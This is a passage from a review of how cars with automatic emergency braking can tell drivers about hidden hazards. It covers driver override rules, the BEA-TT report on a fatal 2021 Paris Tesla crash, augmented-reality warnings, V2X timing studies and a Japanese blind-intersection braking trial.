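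They also point out that silence has an advantage when the computer is wrong. If it wrongly infers that a driver is about to change lanes, it may stiffen the wheel, but a driver who is not steering will never notice. Adding a sound to explain the intervention would turn this unnoticed error into a nuisance alarm. The system could avoid this by giving the trigger cue only when the driver pushes against the wheel, which is also when the driver needs it.

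### The trouble with override

An override protects against the machine's errors. If the car brakes for nothing on a busy road, the driver can press the accelerator and avoid being hit from behind. But drivers can also cancel correct interventions. If they cancel a share c of them, braking prevents 0.93 × (1 − c) of the accidents. If c is 0.3, braking prevents 0.65 of them, no better than the original warning.

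Even then, braking keeps one advantage over a warning, because it protects a driver who freezes or fails to understand.

Override works well when the driver can tell a correct intervention from a false one, but when the hazard is hidden, the road looks empty in both cases. Suppose a car brakes automatically 100 times on a road that looks empty, 80 times for a hidden hazard and 20 times in error. A driver who cannot tell the two apart and cancels half of each cancels 40 correct interventions and 10 false ones. If a trigger cue led the driver to cancel only 10% of the correct interventions but still 50% of the false ones, the driver would cancel 8 correct interventions and the same 10 false ones.

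That improvement depends on the cue being different when the machine is wrong. If the computer misclassifies a reflection as a cyclist and displays "hidden cyclist", the cue will persuade the driver to accept false braking as well. The cue can report only the computer's interpretation, which a driver with no view of the hazard cannot check.

One older European rule for trucks and buses nearly avoids the problem by forbidding the intervention. *Requirements and tests for the type-approval of motor vehicles* requires emergency braking systems to avoid braking by themselves where the driver "would not recognise an impending forward collision". The clause was presumably meant to prevent false braking, but read literally, it would also rule out braking for a cyclist hidden behind a van.

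### Who should have the final say

The usual argument for leaving the final decision to the human begins with responsibility. If the law and the public hold drivers responsible for safety, drivers must be able to control the vehicle. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances.

Another, practical argument is that the machine may be wrong. Seiniger (2021) gives this as the reason drivers can always overrule emergency braking. The system has calculated a crash, but it typically does not register the whole scene and cannot reliably infer what the driver intends. A driver approaching a stopped car may be about to steer around it. Seiniger considers an intervention safe once steering can no longer avoid the crash, since by then the driver has no better plan for the machine to disrupt. This reason for waiting is weaker when the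 hazard is hidden, because the driver has no plan to avoid it.

Inagaki and Sheridan reply that authority is of little use to a driver who lacks information or time. A driver who misunderstands the situation will probably choose the wrong action, and even one who understands it perfectly may have no time to act. They think it may be unwise to blame such drivers just because the system gave them full authority. They conclude that a machine sometimes has to take over without being told to, even in a system designed around the human. Inagaki adds that it may be unrealistic to expect a driver to monitor emergency braking, decide that it is wrong and correct it within a few seconds.

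Another objection is that drivers will stop paying attention if the car handles every emergency. According to Inagaki, this worry led Japanese regulators to treat emergency braking as a way to reduce the damage of a collision, not to avoid one. He doubts that the worry applies to emergency braking, because drivers have little to gain by relying on it. A driver who relies on cruise control can relax or study the route, but relying on emergency braking frees only a few seconds and puts the driver's life at risk.

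Inagaki and Sheridan's compromise is to let the machine start an intervention and the human take back control, as with soft protection. This would satisfy drivers who resent a machine that blocks them, but it does not resolve the difficulty with hidden hazards. Aviation goes further for potential collisions by normally requiring pilots to follow avoidance commands even when they cannot see the other aircraft.

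### What the pedals and the wheel do in current cars

UN Regulation No. 152 covers emergency braking in cars and vans. The Australian Government's draft *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026) reproduces its text, which lets the driver override the system at any time through a conscious action, such as steering or pressing the accelerator to the floor. In a letter to French accident investigators, Tesla (2025) quotes the detailed clauses, under which the driver may interrupt both the warning and the braking by "any positive action" that indicates awareness of the emergency. Using the indicator can count, and each manufacturer lists the actions its cars accept.

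A pedal sensor, however, measures the pedal's position, not what the driver knows. University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *Automatic Emergency Brake System* gives a physical reason the two may differ. When a car brakes hard, the driver's body moves forward, and a foot resting on the accelerator presses it further down. The systems in the paper disable the accelerator during emergency braking, so this has no immediate effect. But a driver who does not realise their foot is on the accelerator could shoot forward when the brakes release. After trials, designers required the driver to move their foot from the accelerator to the brake and back before the car would drive on.

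Steering has a similar weakness. It is a sensible sign of awareness when the driver is swerving around a visible obstacle. But a driver who wrongly thinks the system is braking for the car ahead may also swerve around that car, which cancels the braking meant for a cyclist.

### A fatal override in Paris

*Rapport d'enquête technique sur l'accident d'un véhicule électrique* (2024), by BEA-TT, the French office that investigates land transport accidents, reconstructs a crash in which a driver cancelled emergency braking without realising it. On 11 December 2021 a taxi driver was driving a Tesla Model 3 manually along a Paris street with a 30 km/h limit. The emergency braking came on, probably in error, judging by the camera images and the car's speed. The investigators think the driver mistook it for regenerative braking, which slows an electric car when the driver eases off the accelerator,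 and pressed the pedal hard to keep the car from stopping.

That cancelled the warning and the braking together. The car accelerated for about 20 seconds, with the pedal fully down for most of that time. It hit and killed a cyclist at 118 km/h, then crashed at about 140 km/h and injured about twenty people. BEA-TT concludes that the main cause was the driver's failure to realize that their foot was on the wrong pedal, and lists the ability to cancel the braking with the accelerator as a contributing factor.

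The driver appears to have wrongly blamed the braking on another function of the car rather than on another object on the road. The interface did little to prevent this, since the warning came at the same moment as the braking, only a passenger heard the short sound, and the driver saw no message. Override exists for false interventions like this one, but the driver would still have been better off without the ability to override, because the car would have stopped.

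BEA-TT recommended that Tesla stop letting the accelerator cancel emergency braking, and that France seek to remove this override from the UN regulation. It argued that pressing the accelerator makes little sense when the car is about to hit something, and that override would be better reserved for actions meant to avoid a crash, such as steering or braking.

Tesla replied that this would leave drivers helpless during false braking, with a risk of serious injury from a rear-end collision, particularly above 70 km/h. It added that the current regulation does not allow such a design. The French ministry's energy and climate directorate (DGEC, 2025) also rejected the idea, maintaining that the system must not prevent a driver from controlling the car through conscious actions. But it agreed that the driver in Paris was not acting consciously in this sense, and that the sudden press should not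 have ended the braking. It proposed that the regulation count an input as an override only if the driver is aware of the emergency braking as well as any emergency.

This test is better than the present one, though it would be hard to carry out with a pedal sensor. It would also not be enough when the hazard is hidden. A driver can know that the car is performing an emergency stop, see an empty road, and deliberately cancel the stop. That driver would need to know what the car had detected to make an informed decision.

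France took the matter to the UN in September 2025. The carmakers' international organisation defended using the accelerator to suppress unwanted braking, and questioned whether the braking rules were the main cause of a crash at 140 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs, *Improving AEBS Reliability*, 2025). Governments have since set up a working group to revise the regulation by September 2028. The summary of the group's tasks in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatic Emergency Braking (AEBS2) reports to GRVA* (2026) includes false activation but not override.

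Regulators already accept elsewhere that a driver may press the accelerator by mistake. UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for 'pedal error'* reports a regulation for systems that detect objects in front of and behind the car and prevent unwanted acceleration. In emergency braking, by contrast, pressing the accelerator overrides the system. Pedal errors may be fairly common in crashes. *Methodology for the Identification of Pedal Misapplication using Event Data Recorders* found signs of them in 4.6% of weighted events from American crash recorders, compared with earlier estimates of 0.20%.

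### How often drivers override correct braking

No source gives a reliable rate. In the 117 truck cases, about 31% of drivers were pressing the accelerator before the warning and kept pressing it afterwards. Another three drivers (2.6%) accelerated again towards the end of the warning, and Schindler and colleagues suggest that they may have wanted to override the system. Drivers who kept a foot on the pedal could equally have been distracted or have judged that the situation was not urgent, and there was no video to show which.

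A fleet study of 2,000 cars by Flannagan and colleagues, which Schindler and colleagues cite, found that drivers did not brake at all in 48% of the selected interventions. Not braking does not in itself override the system, since the car can still brake by itself. The finding is equally consistent with drivers trusting the system and with drivers never noticing the danger.

The Finnish Crash Data Institute's *Analysis of AEB Fitted Passenger Cars in Fatal Road Crashes in Finland* (2026) examined 75 fatal crashes from 2018 to 2023. Active input from the driver prevented emergency braking in 8 of them, and the system began to brake in only 2. Driver input can therefore override the system when braking is most needed, but these data cannot be used to estimate how often this happens, because a sample of fatal crashes leaves out every case in which the braking worked or the driver was right to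 cancel it.

The clearest comparison is still Muslim and Itoh's simulator experiment, which tested systems with and without override and included hazards in the blind spot. The truck logs concerned a vehicle directly ahead, so they give little guidance on what drivers do when the road looks empty.

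## Showing where a hidden hazard is, and how early

How much a location cue helps a driver identify a hidden hazard depends on its precision. Suppose a pedestrian stands at the kerb 20 m ahead, and a cyclist hidden behind a van is riding 3 m to one side of the pedestrian. From the driver's seat the two are about 9 degrees apart, so a coarser cue could refer to either. If the cyclist is directly behind the pedestrian, the driver cannot tell them apart by direction alone.

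In *How Should Automated Vehicles Communicate Critical Situations?*, Colley, Krauß and colleagues (2021) sort visual cues by how they relate to the scene. From the driver's viewpoint, a "contact-analog" cue appears on the object itself. An "angle-analog" cue points towards the object from elsewhere, as a light below the windscreen can. An "unregistered" cue, such as an ordinary dashboard symbol, has no spatial connection with the road.

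The researchers built an example of each and showed them in virtual reality to 20 people riding in an automated car, which braked for a child, a dog and a blind pedestrian. People trusted the car more and felt safer with any of the displays than with none, but their ratings hardly differed between displays. All three hazards were visible, however, so the passengers could find the cause by looking up, wherever the cue appeared. They would depend more on the display to locate a hidden hazard.

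| Means | Direction | Distance | Kind of object | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directional sound | Side the sound comes from | Pitch or beep rate | Only with speech or a familiar sound | Fits everything on that side |
| Vibration in seat or wheel | Side that vibrates | Strength or pulse rate, roughly | Not shown | Alarms the driver without giving a cause |
| Light strip | Part that lights up | Colour or brightness | Usually not shown | Lit part covers several objects |
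| Dashboard or plain head-up symbol | Arrow or small map | Number or map | Pictogram | Driver may overlook it or fail to match it to the road |
| Augmented reality on the windscreen | Position of the mark | Size and height of the mark | Shape or icon | Mark seems to belong to a visible object |
| Night-vision image | Position in the picture | Size in the picture | The picture itself | Driver watches the screen instead of the road |

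### Sound, vibration and light

A driver can hear a sound while looking the wrong way. Houtenbos, de Winter and colleagues tested directional beeps at simulated crossings where buildings blocked the view of an approaching car (*Concurrent audio-visual feedback for supporting drivers at intersections*, 2017). Once the other car was 67.5 m from the centre of the crossing, the 25 drivers heard beeps through headphones in the ear on the side it was coming from, and a red light blinked on the same side of the speedometer. The beeps became faster and higher in pitch as the other car sped up, with four a second at 30 km/h and almost seven at 50 km/h.

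This code conveys direction and speed but not distance. The beeping for a car at a steady 50 km/h is the same at 60 m as at 10 m, so the driver has to judge how close the car is from how long the beeping has lasted. The code also distinguishes only left from right. That was enough in the experiment, which never had more than one other car at a crossing, but it would be too coarse for a busy street.

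With the display on, drivers went faster on average and coasted less, while the time gap between the two cars stayed about the same. They used the extra information to save time instead of widening their safety margin. This is reasonable if the system detects every approaching vehicle, but a driver who took the absence of beeps to mean the road was clear would approach a cyclist without a radio at a higher speed. The drivers rated the beeps as more useful than the lights. In about half of the encounters, they could already see the other car when the signal began, so the results do not apply only to hidden hazards.

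Vibration is harder to ignore than a light. Van den Beukel, van der Voort and Eger (2016), in *Supporting the changing driver's task*, note that people perceive even a mild vibration as fairly urgent, but that touch can convey fewer distinct messages than vision. They tested an interface for partly automated cars that used lights to direct attention outside the vehicle and vibrated the seat when the driver had to intervene. Compared with warning sounds alone, the interface helped drivers detect hazards and, in some scenarios, improved their situation awareness, but it did not help them intervene, possibly because the combination of signals was annoying.

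A stiffening steering wheel is slightly more specific, since it indicates which way not to steer. Two drivers in the Tsukuba experiments still steered that way despite the resistance. Touch probably works best for getting the driver's attention, with another cue to identify the hazard.

A light strip can show a direction that the driver notices without reading anything. Its precision depends on the width of the lit part, which was about 20 cm in the version that Colley and colleagues built. If the driver's eyes are 80 cm away, the lit part covers 14 degrees, or a 5 m stretch at a distance of 20 m. The pedestrian and the cyclist in the example would both fit inside that stretch. A narrower light would separate them, but only if the car tracked the driver's head, because leaning 10 cm to one side changes the direction by about 7 degrees.

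### Symbols for what the driver cannot see

A symbol can identify the kind of hazard, and drivers understand it quickly. *On timing and modality choice with local danger warnings for drivers* reports an experiment on warnings about obstacles that suddenly appear on the road. People needed the least time to interpret an icon, longer for an icon with text, and longer still for text alone. A spoken message took even longer because they had to wait for it to finish.

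Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Car-Following Behavior through V2V-Based Beyond-Visual-Range Information Display*, tested how much a driver needs to know about a hidden vehicle. In a simulator, 40 drivers followed a car that was itself following another car. When the front car braked, the car in the middle soon had to brake too. A display low on the windscreen gave drivers information about the front car, in one of four forms:

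- a brake-light icon that turned red when the front car braked
- two car icons whose spacing matched the distance between the two cars ahead
- a car icon whose size represented the time gap between them
- live video from the car in the middle

The last three forms also let drivers know that the front car was braking, though less plainly in the spacing display and the video.

The simplest display, the brake-light icon, did best overall. Drivers braked 0.65 seconds sooner with it than with no display, a difference of about 10 m at the higher speed in the experiment. It also increased the shortest time to collision, and drivers did not look at that part of the windscreen significantly more than when it was empty. The time-gap icon shortened reactions by about as much, but drivers looked at it more. The spacing display and the video did not significantly shorten reactions.

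The video contained all the information in the other three displays, but it did not measurably improve safety and it took drivers' eyes off the road ahead. Gu and colleagues suggest that drivers found it hard to judge distance from the picture. Live video may be the most convincing evidence of a hidden hazard, but a driver has to search it for the important part.

Two features of the experiment favoured the icon. The researchers explained each display in advance and asked drivers to explain it back, so nobody had to guess what a red circle meant. The hidden car was also always directly beyond the car in front, so the icon did not have to indicate a direction. At a crossing with several parked vans, a red circle would warn drivers of a hazard without showing them where it was. Gu and colleagues add that drivers with the simple icon tended to brake whenever it turned red, which is unnecessary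 if the car in front is far away.

### Why a hidden object is harder to mark

Augmented reality seems to solve the problem of showing where a hazard is, because it can draw a box on the windscreen exactly at that spot. In *Ergonomic Design and Evaluation of Augmented Reality Based Cautionary Warnings*, Plavšić, Bubb and colleagues tested this with 24 drivers in a simulator. At each critical junction, something blocked the driver's view of a vehicle coming from ahead or from the right. About five seconds before a possible collision, the driver saw one of four symbols: a flat warning sign with a sketch of the situation, a small overhead map, an arrow in the scene with an icon of the hazard, or a bracket-like box around the hidden vehicle.

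The researchers had expected the box to be easy to understand, because drivers would not have to translate a symbol into a place. But drivers rated it the least helpful for understanding the situation. They preferred the map, followed by the arrow. Drivers saw each symbol twice in a row, and the second time they had ten accidents with the box and one with the map.

A box around a pedestrian in the open is easy to read because the driver sees both together, but if a cyclist is hidden behind a van, the driver sees a box around part of the van's side. The display itself would naturally lead the driver to think the car has detected the van, and the driver may then steer away from the van and towards the cyclist.

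The more fundamental difficulty is how people perceive depth. Livingston, Dey and colleagues explain in *Pursuit of "X-ray Vision" for Augmented Reality* that, at any distance, the strongest cue to which of two objects is nearer is that the nearer one blocks the view of the other. Drawing a picture of the cyclist over the van reverses this cue, so that it places the cyclist in front of the van. A see-through display also weakens the cue, because it adds light to the view and usually cannot black out what lies behind. The driver sees the van through the picture of the cyclist, so neither clearly blocks the other.

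Other depth cues could help, but they are weaker at driving distances. The difference between the images in the two eyes shrinks as objects get farther away. The size of the picture indicates distance only if the driver knows how large the real object is. Height in the field of view also helps, because farther objects on flat ground appear higher, closer to the horizon.

That last cue requires great precision. If the driver's eyes are 1.2 m above the road, a point on the ground 20 m away is 3.4 degrees below the horizon, and a point 25 m away is 2.7 degrees below it. Only 0.7 degrees separate a cyclist behind the van from one in front of it. A car's nose dips when it brakes. If it dips by 0.7 degrees and the display does not correct for this, a mark meant for 25 m will appear at 20 m. The error would occur just as the driver looks for the reason the car is braking. *Automotive Augmented Reality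 Head-Up Displays*, a review of the optics by Zhou, Qiao and colleagues (2024), concludes that such displays cannot yet truly merge virtual images with the real road.

A mark can also be out of date. If the latest radio message from a cyclist riding at 15 km/h is one second old, the cyclist has moved about 4 m since sending it. New Atlas gives a similar example for a system that transmits video from the vehicle ahead so that a driver can see past it before overtaking. The video arrived 200 milliseconds late. If the oncoming car and the overtaking car are both doing 90 km/h, that delay makes the oncoming car appear 10 m farther away than it is.

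The small map avoids the depth problem by showing the driver's car, the obstruction and the hazard in separate places, but the driver has to look at it and relate it to the road. In an earlier experiment by Tönnis and Klinker, which Plavšić and colleagues cite, drivers reacted faster to a three-dimensional arrow pointing towards a danger than to a view from above. The two results are compatible if a map is better for understanding a situation and an arrow for reacting quickly. A driver with five seconds to spare can read a map, but an arrow with a bicycle icon is probably better during a partial brake that starts less than two seconds before the collision.

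### Darkness and blind spots

A pedestrian on an unlit road is easier to mark than one behind a van, because nothing blocks the driver's line of sight and a mark at the pedestrian's position does not contradict any depth cue. Bergmeier and Lange found that marking pedestrians in place in a night-vision system worked better than showing an ordinary symbol with no fixed position. Plavšić and colleagues contrast that finding with their own and conclude that marking an object in place suits hazards within the driver's view, while a map suits hidden ones.

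Many night-vision systems show an infrared picture on a screen. The picture shows what kind of object is ahead and in which direction, without any symbols to learn. But the driver has to look down, find the warm shape, and work out where it is on the road. An infrared camera also cannot see through a van or a wall, so a picture with no warm shapes is no evidence that nothing is behind one.

Hazards beside or behind the car are also hard to mark, because the driver is not looking where the mark should go. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ARHUD design for dynamic spatial information presentation to improve driver situation awareness*, map the car's surroundings onto the windscreen. A hazard in a blind spot appears at the edge of the windscreen, in a colour that represents its distance. In a simulator experiment with 60 drivers, this design improved hazard detection and the way drivers divided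 their attention, compared with an earlier augmented-reality design, a display inside the car and sound alerts. Drivers would have to learn that a mark at the edge means "behind you", because they could take one at the left edge to refer to something ahead on the left, such as a parked car.

You, Zhang and colleagues also report that a head-up display of "invisible" dangers improved awareness and reaction times, whether people drove themselves or let the car drive. The evidence therefore suggests that designers can show hidden hazards on the windscreen, but should not simply reuse the graphics that work for visible ones.

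### Attention the display takes away

A driver who looks at a mark may miss something else, even something close to it. *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard, 2025) reviews the evidence, which first came from aviation. In an early NASA experiment, pilots using a head-up display took longer to notice an aircraft taxiing onto their runway than pilots who looked down at their instruments, and two of eight never noticed it. The sample was small, but Wickens and Long later found the same delay in a better-controlled simulator study.

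The form of the graphics affects how often people miss things. Pilots were less likely to miss things when the symbols overlaid real features, such as the edges of the runway. A "tunnel" drawn in the sky to guide the aircraft made misses more likely, apparently because it held the pilot's attention and corresponded to nothing outside. On the road, two recent studies found that drivers were less likely to miss pedestrians or braking cars when these had boxes around them. A mark for a hidden cyclist falls somewhere between the runway outline and the tunnel, because it corresponds to a real object that the driver cannot see.

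Changing the angle of AR graphics does not seem to keep drivers from missing events. *Spatial Plane Positioning of AR-HUD Graphics* (2025) compared graphics that lay flat on the road, stood upright, or combined both. The angle had no significant effect on how often participants missed events, for either navigation arrows or collision warnings, though upright collision warnings required the least effort. Participants watched videos and pressed buttons, so the results may not apply exactly to driving.

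Drivers may also come to depend on the marks. In the second experiment of *Differences in drivers’ dependence on AR warning information in urban driving environments* (2025), pedestrians ran into the road three times, and on one random occasion the usual warning did not appear. In daylight, novice drivers relied on the warnings more than experienced drivers did. At night, when driving demanded more attention, neither group relied on them much. An attentive driver could see these pedestrians without a mark, but a driver who has learned that no mark means no hazard would have no other way to know about a hidden cyclist.

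### Two seconds earlier, or more detail

*Specificity and timing of advisory warnings based on cooperative perception* (Naujoks and Neukum, 2014) compared warning drivers earlier with giving them more detail about the hazard. In a simulator, 21 drivers encountered a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars, a cyclist crossing at a junction, and a turning vehicle that took their right of way. A head-up display with a quiet sound warned them either at the last moment when a warning could still help or two seconds earlier. The warnings showed the type of road user, the direction they were heading in, both, or neither.

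The earlier warnings changed how people drove and made the situations less critical. The added detail had little effect on driving but made drivers think the warnings were much more useful.

This makes sense for a warning, because a driver who learns that a conflict is coming can slow down without knowing whether it involves a cyclist or a pedestrian. But the experiment did not test what happens when the car brakes by itself and the driver has to decide whether to cancel the braking. Detail could matter more in that case, because it lets the driver tell a hidden hazard from a fault. Drivers' higher ratings of the detailed warnings may be a sign of this, since a driver who finds a system useful is less likely to turn it off. With 21 drivers, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on behaviour.

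A confusing picture may do harm even when a more detailed one does little good, which would reconcile this result with the ten accidents that drivers had with the floating box. If so, a designer with limited time should make the warning early and unambiguous before adding detail.

*Effectiveness of advisory warnings based on cooperative perception* (Naujoks, Grattenthaler and colleagues, 2015) reports a second experiment, on when early warnings are most useful. Twenty drivers completed a range of situations on open road and at junctions, both with and without a warning two seconds before the last moment when it would be useful. Some conflicts were easier to anticipate than others, and in some an obstruction blocked the view.

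Without warnings, most critical situations arose when drivers had little reason to expect a conflict, and a blocked view made them more frequent. So a van that hides a cyclist is most dangerous where the driver isn't expecting cyclists. That driver is also the most likely to dismiss a warning. But in the experiment, warnings clearly reduced critical encounters, especially the surprising ones, which suggests that drivers acted on them, at least when the warnings were always right.

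### How much earlier drivers want to know

If two seconds help, more time might help further. In *Perfect Timing*, Werneke, Kleen and Vollrath (2014) had 24 people choose the best timing for a two-stage system that reports hazards before they are visible. On average, the participants wanted the first message, which only informs, 26.5 seconds before the hazard and the second, a warning, 12.1 seconds before. These times were about the same in town, on rural roads and on the motorway.

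| Speed | Distance at 26.5 seconds | Distance at 12.1 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 368 m | 168 m |
| 100 km/h | 736 m | 336 m |
| 130 km/h | 957 m | 437 m |

At motorway speed, the preferred first message would have to come from beyond the 800 m range of Volkswagen's radios, so another vehicle or a roadside unit would need to relay it.

*Timing of early warning stages in a multi stage collision warning system* (2016) adds that the preferred distance depends on how quickly the car is closing in on the hazard. Drivers approaching slow traffic at about 100 km/h wanted the second message 249 m ahead if the traffic was moving at 25 km/h, but 186 m ahead if it was moving at 50 km/h. Dividing each distance by the difference in speed gives 12.0 and 13.4 seconds, close to the earlier figure. Drivers seem to think about the time left before they reach the hazard.

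The warnings drivers prefer may not be the ones that prevent the most crashes. *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions* (2024), a simulator study from Ingolstadt, Germany, cites two earlier studies of warning times. In one, 30 drivers each went through 16 urban collision scenarios, and warnings 5 to 8 seconds before the collision improved safety most. In the other, which had 40 drivers, longer warning times reduced situation awareness during normal driving because drivers relied on the warnings.

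Early warnings also give the driver more chances to mistake something else for the hazard, so the earlier the warning, the more the driver needs to know where the hazard is. At 50 km/h, a driver who receives a message 26.5 seconds ahead will travel 368 m before reaching the hazard. In a town, that could take them past two junctions and dozens of parked cars. Anything that moves along the way could seem to be the hazard, and a driver who slows for a van pulling out may then relax, thinking the danger has passed.

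Moving hazards limit how early a useful warning can be. A cyclist who will reach the crossing in 12 seconds at 15 km/h is still 50 m away, and may turn off or stop. A system that warned this early about every cyclist would mostly warn about people who never cross the car's path. The system can warn earlier about a broken-down car or a queue, because it will probably still be there when the driver arrives.

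### A broken-down car around the bend

The Ingolstadt study used a hidden hazard to find out whether a warning with no visible cause would confuse drivers, make them search for the cause and slow their reactions.

The 32 participants, aged 24 to 46, first read an explanation of V2X based on Volkswagen's manual. They then drove along a simulated forest road with a 100 km/h speed limit, in clear weather and with little traffic. A car had broken down just beyond a bend, where a tree hid it until the driver was 44 m away. At the speed limit, a driver covers that distance in 1.6 seconds.

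Half of the participants received a warning 250 m before they reached the car, or 9 seconds away at the speed limit. The warning copied Volkswagen's real design, with a tone and an image next to the speedometer. The image showed the distance to the car, which updated every 50 m without another sound. The other half received no warning.

| Measure | With warning | Without warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average time looking away from the road before the car appeared | 1.83 s | 0.43 s |
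| Average steering reaction once the car appeared | 0.61 s | 0.57 s |
| Average braking reaction once the car appeared | 0.60 s | 0.78 s |
| Average speed when passing the car | 49 km/h | 81 km/h |
| Drivers who said the car surprised them | 44% | 100% |

Almost 70% of the warned drivers braked when the warning came, and another 12.5% eased off the accelerator. About a fifth did not react. When the car appeared, more than a third of the warned drivers avoided it by braking alone, while every driver without a warning had to steer around it.

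The difference in speed explains why. A driver doing 81 km/h who reacts in 0.7 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 47 m to stop, slightly more than the 44 m available. At 49 km/h, the same driver needs about 21 m. The warning slowed drivers before the car came into view, so it hardly mattered that reaction times afterwards did not differ significantly between the groups.

The warned drivers looked away from the road for longer, but almost always at the warning. Only two looked at the surroundings or the rear-view mirror. The researchers conclude that leaving the cause out of the warning did not lead drivers to search for it in a harmful way.

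The distance reading worked less well. Although 87.5% of the warned drivers called it helpful, two-thirds did not notice that it changed, and some found it hard to interpret. Several of those still surprised by the car said they could not judge the distance or had seen nothing to connect with the warning. A distance in metres is precise, but a driver approaching a bend has to work out where on the road that is.

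The same drivers later followed a slower car and received a false warning that it was braking hard. More than two-thirds took their foot off the accelerator, and only 6% in each group braked. They could check this warning by looking ahead, and seem to have done so.

### Do unseen causes distract drivers?

The Ingolstadt results make one version of this fear less plausible. An alert driver on a quiet road, who has just learned that the car can report hazards out of sight, will probably slow down without looking around for the reason. But the study compared warned and unwarned drivers, and the broken-down car was hidden from both groups. Isolating the effect of not seeing the cause would have required giving some warned drivers a clear view of it. *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions* cites a motorway experiment with 36 drivers that came closer to doing this. In that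 experiment, warnings shortened braking reactions whether or not the driver could see the braking vehicle.

The eye tracking could also have missed some searching. The researchers counted glances at the instruments, mirrors and side of the road as looking away, so a driver who searched the road ahead for the cause would have appeared to be driving normally.

More importantly, the forest road had no van, pedestrian or car ahead that could have seemed to explain the warning, so the experiment could not have detected misattribution even if drivers are prone to it. A harder test would put a second car in plain view on the verge, 150 m before the hidden one. A driver could slow down for that car, pass it, decide that the warning was over and speed up again into the bend. The changing distance reading would show that the hazard was still ahead, but two-thirds of the warned drivers at Ingolstadt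 did not notice the reading change.

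## Slowing down for a hazard that may not be there

A mark on the windscreen or a distance reading has to refer to an object. When a car slows at a blind corner for a possible hazard, there is no object to mark or measure, and usually none appears. The car is responding to the corner itself, which the driver can see but may not connect with the braking. When the side street is empty, the car seems to have slowed for no reason.

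Careful drivers slow down at blind corners. *Effects of a Driver Assistance System with Foresighted Deceleration Control* (Saito, Yoshimi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that slows the car for them, for cases in which emergency braking comes too late. Near-miss recordings from Japanese taxis include pedestrians and cyclists who appeared from blind spots so suddenly that existing emergency braking could not have prevented a crash.

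### From the map to the brakes

The system uses a digital map of blind intersections and does not search for pedestrians. The car finds its position on the map by recognising crosswalks, stop lines and painted markings. When the car is less than 7.5 seconds from the blind spot at its current speed, a sound and an icon on a head-up display indicate the intersection's distance and visibility to the driver. At 5 seconds, the icon changes to Japan's "slow down" road sign and the car starts to brake. The braking ends 1.86 m before the blind spot.

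At 30 km/h, the icon appears about 63 m before the blind spot and braking starts about 42 m before it. Slowing to the target speed of 8.36 km/h over that distance takes an average deceleration of 0.8 m/s², a fifth of the partial brake that Zimmermann and colleagues propose for a cyclist reported by radio. The driver sees the reason about 2.5 seconds before feeling the brakes, and so has less need to search for a cause afterwards.

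The accelerator has no effect during the intervention, so a driver who thinks the slowdown is pointless cannot use it to cancel the slowdown. If the driver also brakes, the car follows whichever braking demand is stronger. The main risk of a poor explanation is therefore that people will dislike the system and turn it off.

### Why 8.36 km/h

The target speed is the highest at which emergency braking could still prevent a collision if someone darted out. Driving instructors passed the test intersection at an average of 8.36 km/h. Saito and colleagues calculated almost the same speed from these assumptions: a cyclist moving at 3 m/s and 0.5 m from the wall, a car 1.6 m from the wall, a reaction time of 0.6 seconds and a deceleration of 6 m/s².

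At 8.36 km/h, or 2.32 m/s, the car covers 2.32 × 0.6 = 1.39 m before the brakes act and 2.32²/(2 × 6) = 0.45 m while stopping, a total of 1.84 m. The intervention ends 1.86 m from the blind spot, so a car at that point can still stop just short of it.

Simple geometry shows roughly how the assumptions combine. Let v be the car's speed, u the cyclist's speed, g the gap between the car and the wall, d the distance between the cyclist and the wall, τ the reaction time and a the deceleration. If the cyclist is on course to meet the car's front corner, the wall hides the cyclist until the car is vg/u + d from the meeting point. The car can stop in time if:

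vτ + v²/2a ≤ vg/u + d

With the researchers' values, this gives a maximum speed of 7.5 km/h, a little below their own figure. Changing one value at a time shows which assumptions affect the result most.

| Assumption changed | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5 km/h |
| A pedestrian at 1.5 m/s instead of a cyclist at 3 m/s | 23.5 km/h |
| Car passes 2.6 m from the wall instead of 1.6 m | 16.3 km/h |
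| Cyclist rides 1 m from the wall instead of 0.5 m | 11.1 km/h |
| Deceleration of 4 m/s² instead of 6 m/s² | 6.3 km/h |
| Reaction time of 1.5 seconds instead of 0.6 | 1.8 km/h |

Halving the imagined person's assumed speed triples the car's safe speed. A driver who pictures somebody strolling out of the side street may think 20 km/h is cautious enough and find 8 km/h absurd. The last row shows how much the target speed depends on the machine's reaction time. A driver who needed 1.5 seconds to react and had no emergency braking would have to creep past the corner.

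### The test on public roads

Saito and colleagues recruited 70 drivers aged 65 to 85 and 67 aged 22 to 30, and had them drive through Koganei, a city in Tokyo, with an instructor beside them who could stop the car. One group had no support, one had only the sounds and icons, and one had these cues plus the braking. The researchers explained the interface to both supported groups and asked them to use it. Everyone drove 3 km for practice and another 4 km to get used to the system before the 2.5 km evaluation drive.

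The analysis covers 108 of the 137 drivers at one blind intersection. The researchers left out 21 runs in which a real pedestrian or cyclist was nearby and eight in which the driver never released the accelerator.

| Average at the blind intersection | No support | Cues only | Cues and braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, older drivers | 17.2 km/h | 13.4 km/h | 9.0 km/h |
| Speed, younger drivers | 18.3 km/h | 19.6 km/h | 9.8 km/h |
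| Largest head turn, older drivers | 22.8° | 22.0° | 29.0° |
| Largest head turn, younger drivers | 15.4° | 15.3° | 30.0° |

The group with braking differed significantly from both other groups in speed and head turning. The cues alone had no significant effect on either measure. Even in the group with braking, only 6 of 18 older drivers and 7 of 15 younger drivers had released the accelerator before the car began to slow, although the icon had already appeared.

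The lower speed was expected because the car enforced it, but the drivers turned their heads without the car's control. The researchers also calculated what would have happened if a cyclist had ridden out at 3 m/s and the car had made an emergency stop. With the braking, the car would have avoided the cyclist in every run. For younger drivers with cues only, the worst-case impact speed averaged 16 km/h.

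Most drivers in both age groups rated both kinds of support as useful and satisfying, on scales from −2 to +2. Older drivers felt that the braking interrupted their driving more than the cues did. These ratings may be more favorable than drivers in general would give, because the eight drivers who never released the accelerator probably saw the least reason to slow down. Saito and colleagues acknowledge that acceptance among such drivers needs further study.

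### Did the braking teach drivers to look?

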